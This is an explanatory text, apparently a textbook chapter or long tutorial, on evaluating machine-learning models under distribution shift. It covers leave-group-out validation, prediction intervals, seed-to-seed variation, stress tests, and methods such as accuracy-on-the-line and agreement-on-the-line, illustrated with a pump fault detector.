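The mixed folds overestimated every model's performance, even though their scores varied little from fold to fold. The leave-source-out estimates were close to the truth on average but more variable for three of the four models. Leinonen and colleagues also computed an AUC that pools all the diagnoses. The mixed folds overestimated this AUC by 0.06 to 0.18, while the average leave-source-out errors were between −0.02 and +0.01. Leave-source-out had a smaller typical error in all eight comparisons, though only slightly smaller for the transformer.

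An average over only five turns is rough. The residual network's mean error of −0.006 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true bias could be several hundredths in either direction. XGBoost's standard error is about 0.01, which makes its near-zero bias more convincing. More than 70% of the ECGs came from China, so the results are weaker evidence about hospitals elsewhere.

Leinonen and colleagues also developed models at one hospital and tested them at others. The 5-fold cross-validation estimate of AUC from the first hospital was higher than the average AUC at the others in 39 of 40 comparisons, by as much as 0.24.

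### When recordings vary more than seeds

In *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (Shulman, 2026), the benefit of training on the test recordings was smaller and less certain. Shulman trained networks to predict the flight of a 27-gram drone from its motor commands, and tested them on 26 complete flight recordings. He trained one version on 16,000 windows from other recordings, and a second with 4,000 of these replaced by windows from the test recordings, using the same 20 seeds for both.

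Before running these seeds, Shulman set two conditions for concluding that the overlap made the model look better. The error in predicted position after one second had to be at least 10% lower, and the 95% interval for the difference had to exclude zero. The error was 12.1% lower, at 0.262 m instead of 0.299 m, but the interval ran from −0.0735 to +0.0011 m. The result was therefore negative, because it failed the second condition. The intervals at half a second and two seconds did exclude zero, but he had designated those as secondary and did not change his conclusion.

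Differences between recordings accounted for 95.9% of the variance of the average effect, differences between seeds for 1.1%, and the interaction between the two for 3.0%. Doubling the number of seeds would therefore shorten the interval by only about 1%, while doubling the number of recordings would shorten it by about 29%.

Accounting only for variation across seeds would have led to the opposite conclusion. Shulman's figures imply that treating the 26 recordings as fixed gives an interval of about −0.044 to −0.029 m, entirely below zero. That interval would be valid only for those 26 flights.

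The effect also depended on the type of flight. For the 12 flights that traced a three-leaved loop, training on the test recordings made almost no difference. For the single flight with specially varied motor commands, it reduced the error by 0.376 m. One likely reason is that many of the held-out flights repeated manoeuvres already in the training data, so the networks had little to gain from those exact recordings. Shulman notes that his test measures performance on a new recording of similar flights, not on new manoeuvres.

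### What to expect in a thirteenth condition

The pump team now trains its twelve networks, leaving a different operating condition out of the training data for each. The scores on the held-out conditions are 52, 55, 61, 64, 67, 70, 72, 75, 78, 81, 86 and 91%. They average 71%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The average is 24 points below the 95.0% from the random folds, and the standard deviation is 20 times the 0.6-point spread across seeds.

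There are two intervals that the team could compute from these scores. A confidence interval for the mean describes the average accuracy over many new conditions:

$$71 \pm 2.201 \times \frac{12}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 63\% \text{ to } 79\%$$

The multiplier 2.201 comes from the t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom. A plant that will use one new condition needs a prediction interval, which also allows for how much a single condition can differ from the average:

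$$71 \pm 2.201 \times 12\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{12}} \approx 44\% \text{ to } 98\%$$

So the detector might work very well in the thirteenth condition or do no better than guessing. The corrected cross-validation interval of 93.5% to 96.5% did not reflect this because it applied only to the twelve known conditions. If the plant needs at least 80% accuracy, the same calculation gives a new condition about a one-in-four chance of reaching it, and three of the twelve conditions did reach it.

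Part of the 12 points is sampling noise, because each score comes from only 100 windows. If those windows are independent, the noise has a standard deviation of about 4 points. Removing it would leave about 11 points of real variation between conditions, so the interval would hardly change.

The team can also use these scores to work out how much its 1,200 windows are worth for a claim about new conditions. Baygin and colleagues give the usual approximation for N records in groups of size m:

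$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between records in the same group. The pump scores imply a correlation of about 0.06 between the detector's errors within a condition. With 100 windows per condition, even this small correlation makes the 1,200 windows equivalent to only about 170 independent ones. Recording another thousand windows in the same twelve conditions would barely help, but recording a few in each of several new conditions would help more.

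The prediction interval assumes that accuracy varies roughly normally between conditions. This can't be exactly true near 100%, and twelve scores are too few to check it closely. A simpler calculation avoids the assumption by using only the ranking of the scores. If the new condition is exchangeable with the other twelve, its score is equally likely to take any of the 13 places in the ranking. It therefore has an 11 in 13 chance, about 85%, of falling between the lowest and highest of the twelve scores, 52% and 91%. The team would need 39 conditions for this range to cover a new one 95% of the time. The calculation treats the scores as comparable, although each network trained on a slightly different set of conditions.

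Both calculations also assume that the new condition resembles the ones the team sampled. Engineers usually choose test conditions on a grid of speeds and loads, not at random. A new speed inside the grid may be easier than the interval suggests, and one outside it may be much harder. The two flow conditions where the leak detector scored exactly 33.3% were at the edge of the grid. The pump team should plot accuracy against speed and load before relying on the interval.

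### Objections to splitting by group

An estimate from only a few groups is noisy, sometimes severely so. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* split a bearing dataset into 16 blocks of consecutive readings and kept each block whole. Some test sets lacked entire classes, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 65% across seeds. With 44 smaller blocks, every class was present, but accuracy still ranged from 20% to 60%, with a mean of 30.0 ± 15.5%. The study attributes the remaining variation to a shortage of data.

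A prediction interval can be meaningless when there are very few groups. In another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, a model's accuracy is 93.0 ± 1.1% when the folds mix data from three medical centres, but 89%, 80% and 61% when each centre is held out in turn. Applying the pump team's formula to those three scores gives an interval from 6% to 148%. Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each centre instead. The 61% is more informative than the ± 1.1% for someone deciding whether to install the model at a fourth centre.

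Having few groups can also make the estimate too low. Leinonen and colleagues point out that leaving out one of two or three hospitals removes much of the variety from the training data, while the final model will train on all of them. The pump team leaves out only one of its twelve conditions, so its 71% estimate is probably a little too low, but this is unlikely to explain much of the 24-point drop.

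A random split can be the right choice when deployment repeats known conditions. Leinonen and colleagues consider ordinary k-fold cross-validation suitable when several hospitals develop a model for their own use. If the plant will run its pumps only in the twelve recorded conditions, holding out a condition would measure performance on new conditions, which the model won't face. The team should still hold out whole recordings, since the plant will be making new ones. If the model is likely to be used in both known and new conditions, Baygin and colleagues advise reporting the two estimates separately rather than averaging them.

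Another objection is that a better split doesn't produce a better model. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a published exchange about Saeb and colleagues' paper, Little argues that splitting by subject doesn't fix an important problem. A detector that relies on recognising conditions will keep doing so however the team tests it, but the group split can show the team that it needs more varied data or a different model. The team can also use the split to compare candidate models, provided that it holds some conditions back for a final test.

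The most serious limitation is that groups from one study may be too alike. The pump team's conditions share a measurement campaign, a labelling procedure and probably many of the same pumps. Splitting by condition can therefore leave the same damaged bearing in both training and test data. Supporting a claim about new pumps would require splitting the data by pump. Leaving out one of Suleiman and colleagues' flow conditions still tests the detector on the same pipe with the same sensors.

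Splitting the data by group will not expose a misleading cue that every group shares. If the team recorded most of its faulty pumps with the humming data logger in all twelve conditions, the detector that follows the hum would score about 98% on each condition held out of training, with little spread between conditions. To find the problem, the team would need recordings made with other loggers, or a test set in which the hum and the fault are unrelated.

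## Testing the same seeds on shifted data

The pump team already has ten networks that differ only in their seed and score almost the same on windows from P. Testing them on windows recorded under other conditions requires new labelled data but no more training. It can show whether the networks also agree under those conditions and whether their predictions are correct.

### The protocol

D’Amour and colleagues developed this into a test for underspecified failure in 2020. Such failures arise because nothing in the training procedure favours the models that also work elsewhere. The test has four steps:

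1. Train several models that differ only in their seed.
2. Score them on held-out data from P and confirm that they match.
3. Score every model on one or more stress tests, which are evaluations built to check a behaviour that deployment will require.
4. Ask whether the stress-test scores vary more than the scores on P, whether a model's score on P predicts its stress-test score, and whether the differences between models are larger than chance would produce.

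Some researchers compare seeds only on validation data. *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), a study of how a language model detects metaphors, trained ten models and took their "minimal variance" on validation data as confirmation of robustness to random initialisation. Its generalisation experiments used a single seed, 42, so the study does not show how much those results would vary across seeds.

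A large difference between seeds on a stress test is good evidence of underspecification. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence against it, because ten seeds produce only a few of the models that the training procedure could return. D'Amour and colleagues describe their protocol as conservative for this reason.

D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic forecast to show how equally good fits can lead to different predictions. Suppose infected people pass on a disease at a rate of β per day and stay infectious for D days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate β − 1/D but not β or D separately. A disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.3 and D = 10. In the standard equations, the first peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once and the second with about 30%. When they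 fitted simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D given to the fitting program.

### Three kinds of stress test

The easiest stress test is to divide the existing test set into subgroups and score each one separately. The pump team could do this for its twelve operating conditions. Ten networks that all score about 95% overall might still have widely different scores on the windows from one condition.

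A second kind scores the models on data from another distribution. An evaluator can alter the existing test set, for example by blurring photographs, or collect new data in a different way or with a different instrument. The pump team could record new windows with a thicker fluid.

The third kind uses paired inputs that differ only in something that should not affect the answer, and the evaluator counts how often the answer changes. For example, the pump team could add the hum of its data logger to healthy windows recorded without the hum. If a network then classifies those windows as faulty, it is using the hum. Testing on held-out operating conditions could not reveal this.

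### Results on photographs and medical images

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images, starting each copy from the same pretrained weights.

One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies artificial corruptions to the ordinary test photographs, here at the highest of five strengths. Another, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar kinds of objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across seeds.

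| Test | ResNet-50, 50 seeds | Big Transfer, 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.11% | 86.2 ± 0.09% |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4% | 55.5 ± 0.8% |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8% | 46.2 ± 1.9% |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 51.5 ± 0.8% |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3% | 72.3 ± 0.2% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2% | 52.0 ± 0.5% |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied across seeds about 22 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Independent errors on 50,000 test images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, so these differences between networks are real. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and the confidence intervals for the correlations between the two all included zero.

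But the seed explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy, most of which was common to all 50 networks. Average accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points, and a network one standard deviation better than average would score only 2.4 points higher on those images.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model designed for real clinics, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference in variation (p = 0.007).

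Two of the copies also differed in calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth. A clinic using the fifth type could therefore get quite different risk estimates depending on which copy it installed.

### Separating real differences from noise

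Stress-test sets are often small, so part of the spread may be noise. A permutation test estimates how much.

Suppose the pump team records 200 windows with a thick fluid and tests its ten networks on them. The accuracies are 88, 87, 86, 86, 85, 84, 60, 57, 55 and 52%, with a mean of 74% and a standard deviation of 15.6 points. For each window, the team marks each network's answer right or wrong, then shuffles the ten marks among the networks. This leaves each window as hard as before but removes any tendency for one network to do better than another. The team then recalculates the ten accuracies and their standard deviation.

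The p-value is the share of 10,000 such shuffles that produce a spread at least as large as the observed one. At a mean accuracy of 74%, shuffled scores on 200 windows would have a standard deviation of at most about 3.3 points, so practically no shuffle would reach the observed 15.6. On the ordinary test windows, the observed spread was 0.60 points, and unrelated errors would give about 0.54. Roughly a quarter of shuffles would match or exceed 0.60, so the ten networks show no clear difference on P.

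D'Amour and colleagues found the same contrast on photographs. The spread on ObjectNet was larger than random errors would explain for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and Big Transfer (p = 0.000 to three decimal places), but the spread on ordinary ImageNet photographs was not (p = 0.203 and 0.474). A standard deviation of 0.2 points on ObjectNet, though small, therefore reflects real differences between the networks.

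Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. To check whether small subgroups explained this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and measured the variation within these random groups. Accuracy varied more than expected in only one of the four skin types they tested (p = 0.03). With four independent tests, chance would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it is much weaker evidence than the photographs provide.

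Real differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for seed variation to a statistical test used in medical imaging, so more evidence is needed to claim an improvement.

### Models that learn different rules

In language tasks, seeds have produced much larger differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average.

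McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%, so the average model was relying heavily on the shortcut.

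The same 100 models gave similar results to one another on other sentence types. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", they almost always wrongly inferred that the senators helped the managers. No model scored above 4% on these sentences. The failure on passives was therefore structural, unlike the underspecified failure on swaps. A team that had tested only passives would have found little spread and concluded that the seed did not matter.

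D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Accuracy on the ordinary test again stayed within about one point. The correlation between a model's rank on the ordinary test and its rank on HANS was only 0.07, compared with about 0.4 for a test with added spelling errors. Results on the different stress tests were also weakly correlated with one another.

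Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the seed can also change what a system pursues. They trained over 1,000 agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In the main experiment, an agent received a reward for reaching a yellow line in a small maze. Colour and shape always identified the same object during training, so the reward did not determine whether the agent should follow colour or shape.

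They then removed the yellow line and gave each of 100 agents a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour in 1,000 new mazes. Most agents chose the gem over a red line. When the line was green, many chose it and others chose the gem. Most agents in both tests still moved competently. A trained agent takes about four steps to reach a goal, compared with 96 for one that moves at random.

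The explanation is that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on green will treat a green line as the goal, which looks like a preference for shape. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. About half of these agents preferred a red line and half a green one, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and a red line.

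Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable. An evaluator would need about 1,500 seeds to have a 95% chance of including such an agent. They acknowledge that their simplified maze may be too uniform for agents to learn anything more general, so these proportions may not carry over to richer environments.

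### Scores that fall into two clusters

With thick fluid, six of the pump networks score above 80% and four score 60% or below. None scores close to the mean of 74%, so "74 ± 15.6%" would not describe any of them.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found this pattern in two models trained to decide whether two objects in an image were the same. The better model was a vision transformer pretrained by matching images to captions and then fine-tuned on pairs of squiggles. Its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and between 96.7% and 99.1% on three other kinds of object. Four seeds scored close to 100% on all three other kinds, but the fifth did substantially worse on each. The second model was a different network fine-tuned on handwritten characters, and two of its five seeds did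 substantially worse.

The main results are medians of five scores, which don't change however low the two lowest scores are, so they did not reveal these failures. Tartaglini and colleagues mention the failures in a footnote and plot every seed in an appendix. The runs differed only in how the training data were batched, and this was enough to determine whether a model learned a general rule.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, a task they designed so that the possible rules were known. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on P. Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings with equal numbers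 of each bracket in an invalid order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one.

Most models followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule on these strings. A small third group used only the first symbol. That rule would have failed on the training data, so these models were applying it only to unfamiliar strings. The number of layers and a training penalty on large weights most influenced which rule a model learned, but the seed mattered too. The choice of architecture can remove the ambiguity between the counting and nesting rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* that LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule.

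Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a transformer had learned without testing it on shifted data. They looked for parts of the network whose attention followed the nesting of ordinary strings, and models with such parts usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. This method might help a team that has no shifted data, but Li and colleagues knew the candidate rules in advance, and the pump team doesn't know what rules its networks might have learned.

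### Whether larger and newer models still differ

Big Transfer provided some evidence that the early results weren't just a weakness of small models, since its copies still differed on corrupted images. More recent experiments suggest that increasing model size reduces these differences on some tasks but can increase them on others.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the final layers of two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 with random weights, using 80 seeds for each size. They then trained the models on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters. One stayed near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or above. But the larger models also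 split into clusters when the share of questions was smaller, so increasing the size had reduced the amount of data needed for consistency. This experiment measured whether models learned a task included in their training, which is easier than coping with a shift.

A second experiment did involve a shift, and the larger models diverged more across seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, but the test sentences distinguished between them. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each larger model applied one rule consistently, but which rule it applied depended on the seed.

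Pretraining seeds can matter more than fine-tuning seeds. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed and finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, only 15 of them generalised well. Of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, two generalised well, about as many as random selection would give. On ordinary data, models that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did. Across 14 fine-tuning data orders for each of seven models, the clearly good and clearly bad ones stayed that way, and only borderline ones varied much.

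Runs that start from the same pretrained model can agree closely, as *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) shows. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on worked mathematics solutions with three seeds. After 20 steps, its score had fallen from 94.4 to 49.8 ± 1.8 on a truthfulness test and from 37.5 to 15.5 ± 0.6 on a programming test. By step 160, the programming score had risen to 48.2 ± 0.4, above where it started, but the truthfulness score had recovered only to 88.6 ± 0.6. All three seeds showed the same early drop and later rise.

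Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models trained with different seeds disagreed about the next word. Larger models' predictions grew more similar again late in training, while smaller models' never did. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, which is a reason to expect less agreement on unusual inputs.

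Evidence about the largest models is scarce. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that, because of the cost, researchers rarely compare several seeds even when fine-tuning large models. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining dozens of times would cost far more. The experiments so far give no reason to assume that larger models avoid the problem, particularly when more than one rule fits the training data.

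### When every seed fails alike

The clearest structural failures come from tables of survey answers and medical records. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 prediction tasks, each with a real shift such as a new region or a different type of hospital admission. They repeated part of the study, five methods on three tasks, with three seeds. Each seed changed the starting weights, the order of the training data and the search through 100 hyperparameter settings, so more differed between runs than in most seed experiments.

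One task was to predict high blood pressure, with the training data and the shifted test data drawn from people in different body-mass categories. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 67.0, 67.1 and 67.1% on ordinary data and 59.9, 59.9 and 60.0% on shifted data. The spread was under 0.1 points in both cases, but accuracy was about seven points lower on the shifted data.

A simple neural network on the same task showed a little of both kinds of failure. Its average fell from 66.7% to 59.3%, and its spread across seeds rose from 0.3 to 0.8 points. The shifted test set had over 500,000 records, so test noise can't explain the wider spread. Even so, the seed made far less difference than the shift.

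Gardner and colleagues conclude from these runs that their findings are robust to the choice of seed. This is a fair claim about the benchmark, because another seed would have produced nearly the same drop, but it is not evidence that the models are robust to the shift.

When every seed fails in the same way, the cause may be a shortcut like the hum, but it may also be a change in class proportions or labelling practices. The share of people with high blood pressure was 40% in the ordinary test data and 58% in the shifted data, and across the benchmark, larger changes in class proportions went with larger drops in accuracy. The pump team should compare fault rates and labelling practices before assuming that its networks learned the wrong feature.

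### Reading the four outcomes

To interpret a stress test, a team needs to decide in advance what accuracy it requires. In the table, a mean is high if it meets this requirement. A spread is large if it exceeds the noise in a permutation test and is wide enough that some seeds fail the requirement.

| Mean on shifted data | Spread over seeds | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | The training procedure copes with this shift | Report the result for this shift only, and test the other shifts expected in use |
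| High | Large | Most seeds work and some fail | Report every seed's score, test the exact model before installing it, and look for data that would rule out the failures |
| Low | Small | Structural failure, or a change in labels or class proportions | Check the labels and proportions, then change the data, features or model; more seeds won't help |
| Low | Large | Training allows rules that work and rules that don't | Find out how the good and bad models differ, and add training data that separates the rules |

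If the plant requires 80% accuracy, the pump team's networks have a low mean and a large spread on thick fluid, but six of the ten would pass. The team could install one of these six, but should first score it on fresh thick-fluid windows, because the team chose it for its score on the first set. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Mars networks that scored high on one test set did not reliably score high on a second.

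Choosing a good network also leaves the training procedure unchanged, so if the team retrains the detector next year, the new network could fall into the lower group and would need its own test. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating each stress-test result as applying to one trained model, not to its architecture or learning algorithm.

Better training data is a more lasting remedy, though it may be incomplete. McCoy and colleagues suggest training sets that cover more kinds of sentence, or models with stronger built-in assumptions. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, adding sentences that favoured the correct rule made more seeds learn it. But some seeds still learned the wrong rule even when all the sentences of that type favoured the correct one, possibly because those sentences were too similar. The pump team should therefore record thick-fluid windows at several speeds and loads,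 then repeat the stress test to see whether the lower group disappears.

### Choosing shifts that resemble deployment

A stress test is useful only if it checks something that matters in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the required behaviour explicitly, in a form that a test could prove false. For the pump detector, one requirement might be at least 80% accuracy with any fluid the plant uses. Another might be that changing the data logger never changes the answer. Testing the first requirement takes new recordings, and testing the second takes paired inputs.

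The best source of shifted data is the plant. If the team can't get labelled windows from there, it can change one real factor on its test rig, such as the fluid, the sensor or the technician who assigns the labels. Artificially altering existing windows takes the least work but is the easiest option to get wrong. For example, the team might add random noise to its recordings when the real disturbance at the plant is the regular vibration of a neighbouring machine.

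Relying on synthetic corruptions is risky because they can greatly overstate how much the seed matters for new photographs. ResNet-50's spread across seeds was 22 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as large on the newly taken photographs in ObjectNet. Results on one corruption may not carry over to another either. Correlations between stress tests are weak, so a network that does well on pixelated images may have no advantage on blurred ones.

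Tests on real shifted data may still not represent deployment. Gardner and colleagues accepted a task into TableShift only if well-tuned models lost or gained a statistically significant amount of accuracy under its shift. The benchmark therefore can't show how often shifts do harm in general, and they warn against extending their conclusions to dissimilar shifts. HANS is also selective, because its designers chose sentences on which particular shortcuts fail. A low score on HANS shows that a model relies on those shortcuts, but this might hardly affect a user whose texts rarely contain such sentences.

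Synthetic tests are still good for finding specific weaknesses. If adding the logger's hum changes a network's answers, the team knows the network is sensitive to the hum, however rare it may be at the plant. To estimate accuracy at the plant, the team needs windows that resemble the plant's. It can check how closely an artificial set resembles unlabelled plant recordings by using the same kind of classifier that measures the distance between P and Q.

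## When ordinary test scores do predict scores on shifted data

Researchers have tested thousands of models on both ordinary and shifted data. Under many shifts, models that score higher on P also score higher on Q, often so regularly that a model's score on P predicts its score on Q to within a few points. This is the best evidence that in-distribution results carry over to new conditions, but the prediction uses the score itself, not its spread across seeds.

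### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained models that differed in design, settings, amount of training data and seed. They tested each model on held-out data from P and on a shifted test set, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Their collection of more than 3,000 models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line:

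| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |

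R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. Changing a model's settings, training it for less time or giving it less data moved it along the line.

The line is straight only after a probit transform, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 95% becomes 1.64. If Φ⁻¹ is the transform, the line is

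$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on } P) + b$$

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted this line to CIFAR-10.1, another set of newly collected photographs, and found a slope *a* of 0.842 and an intercept *b* of −0.216. A model with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test would have a predicted value of 0.842 × 1.64 − 0.216 = 1.17, which converts back to 88%. It would make more than twice as many errors on the new photographs, even though their collectors tried to copy the original procedure. A high R² means that the drop can be predicted from the ordinary test score, but the drop can still be large.

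Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines appear. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary, divided by the width of the cloud. If a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, it multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by α/γ, so all the classifiers fall on one line. The shift may also move the clouds in a random direction, but with many input features this hardly affects accuracy, because the direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary.

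This explanation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. That assumption is false when a shortcut they learned, such as the hum, stops working.

The model also requires the clouds to keep their shape, and Miller and colleagues tested this. R² was 0.44 when they added random noise to each pixel independently, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs.

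### Why the line doesn't help with seeds

A line can fit many designs very closely and still be almost useless for comparing seeds of one design. Suppose accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied collection of pump detectors, and a line fits those accuracies with an R² of 0.99. The remaining 1% of the variance corresponds to a scatter of about 1 point around the line (10 × √0.01).

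The pump team's ten networks have an estimated 0.27 points of real variation on P. At 95% accuracy, on a line like the one for CIFAR-10.1, this would correspond to about 0.44 points on Q. That is less than half the scatter around that line, so even each network's true accuracy on P would explain only about a sixth of the variance between seeds on Q. The team's measured scores come from 240 windows, and the differences between them are mostly noise, which reduces the share to about 3%. The weak seed-level correlations that D'Amour and colleagues found on ImageNet stress tests are therefore compatible with a nearly perfect line across designs.

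The prediction does not depend on the spread across seeds. For a design that averages 95% on the ordinary test set, the CIFAR-10.1 line predicts about 88% accuracy on the shifted data, whether its seeds vary by 0.1 points or 1 point.

### Disagreement between seeds as an estimate of error

To fit the line directly, a team needs labelled data from Q, and with enough of it the team could measure accuracy on Q itself. Two methods try to avoid using labels by measuring how often networks' predictions agree.

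Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different seeds and found that the two networks disagree on new images about as often as each is wrong. When only the starting weights differed, networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images.

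Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble, meaning all the networks the training procedure could produce, is calibrated. For example, two random networks disagree on 42% of the windows that 70% of networks call faulty (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these windows are faulty, and a random network misses 30% of those. It also calls 70% of the healthy ones faulty, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%.

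The pump team's networks are not calibrated in this sense, because they all make the same 9 errors. Any two of them disagree only among the 6 disputed windows, on an average of 3.3 of the 240 windows (1.4%), but their error rate is 5%. Measuring disagreement does not count any error that all the seeds share. If ten networks all rely on the hum, they never disagree at the plant, so the method estimates an error of zero when the true error is 50%.

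The proof also applies to shifted data if the ensemble is calibrated on that data. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve pairings of a training style with a different test style. But checking calibration on new data requires labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, add that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an evaluator most needs the estimate.

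### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues' method works even when agreement does not equal accuracy. They compared how often each of many pairs of networks, including pairs with different designs, agreed on P and on Q. The agreements fell on a line when the accuracies did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, and were scattered when the accuracies were. A team can therefore estimate the accuracy line from agreement on unlabelled windows and use it to predict accuracy on Q from accuracy on P.

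For example, suppose the pump team saves three versions of one network during training. Version A is the finished network, with 95% accuracy on held-out windows from P. Versions B and C come from earlier in training and have accuracies of 90% and 80%. The team runs all three on unlabelled windows from the plant and counts how often each pair agrees:

| Pair | Agreement on P (probit) | Agreement at the plant (probit) |
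|---|---|---|
| A and B | 91% (1.34) | 81% (0.88) |
| A and C | 82% (0.92) | 70% (0.52) |
| B and C | 79% (0.81) | 67% (0.44) |

The best-fitting line through the three pairs of probit values has a slope of 0.82 and an intercept of −0.23. For version A, the predicted value is

$$0.82 \times 1.64 - 0.23 = 1.12$$

which converts to an accuracy of 87%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 68% for C. Baek and colleagues also describe a refined version, ALine-D, that adjusts each network's estimate using its own agreements with the others. Here it gives the same three answers to the nearest point.

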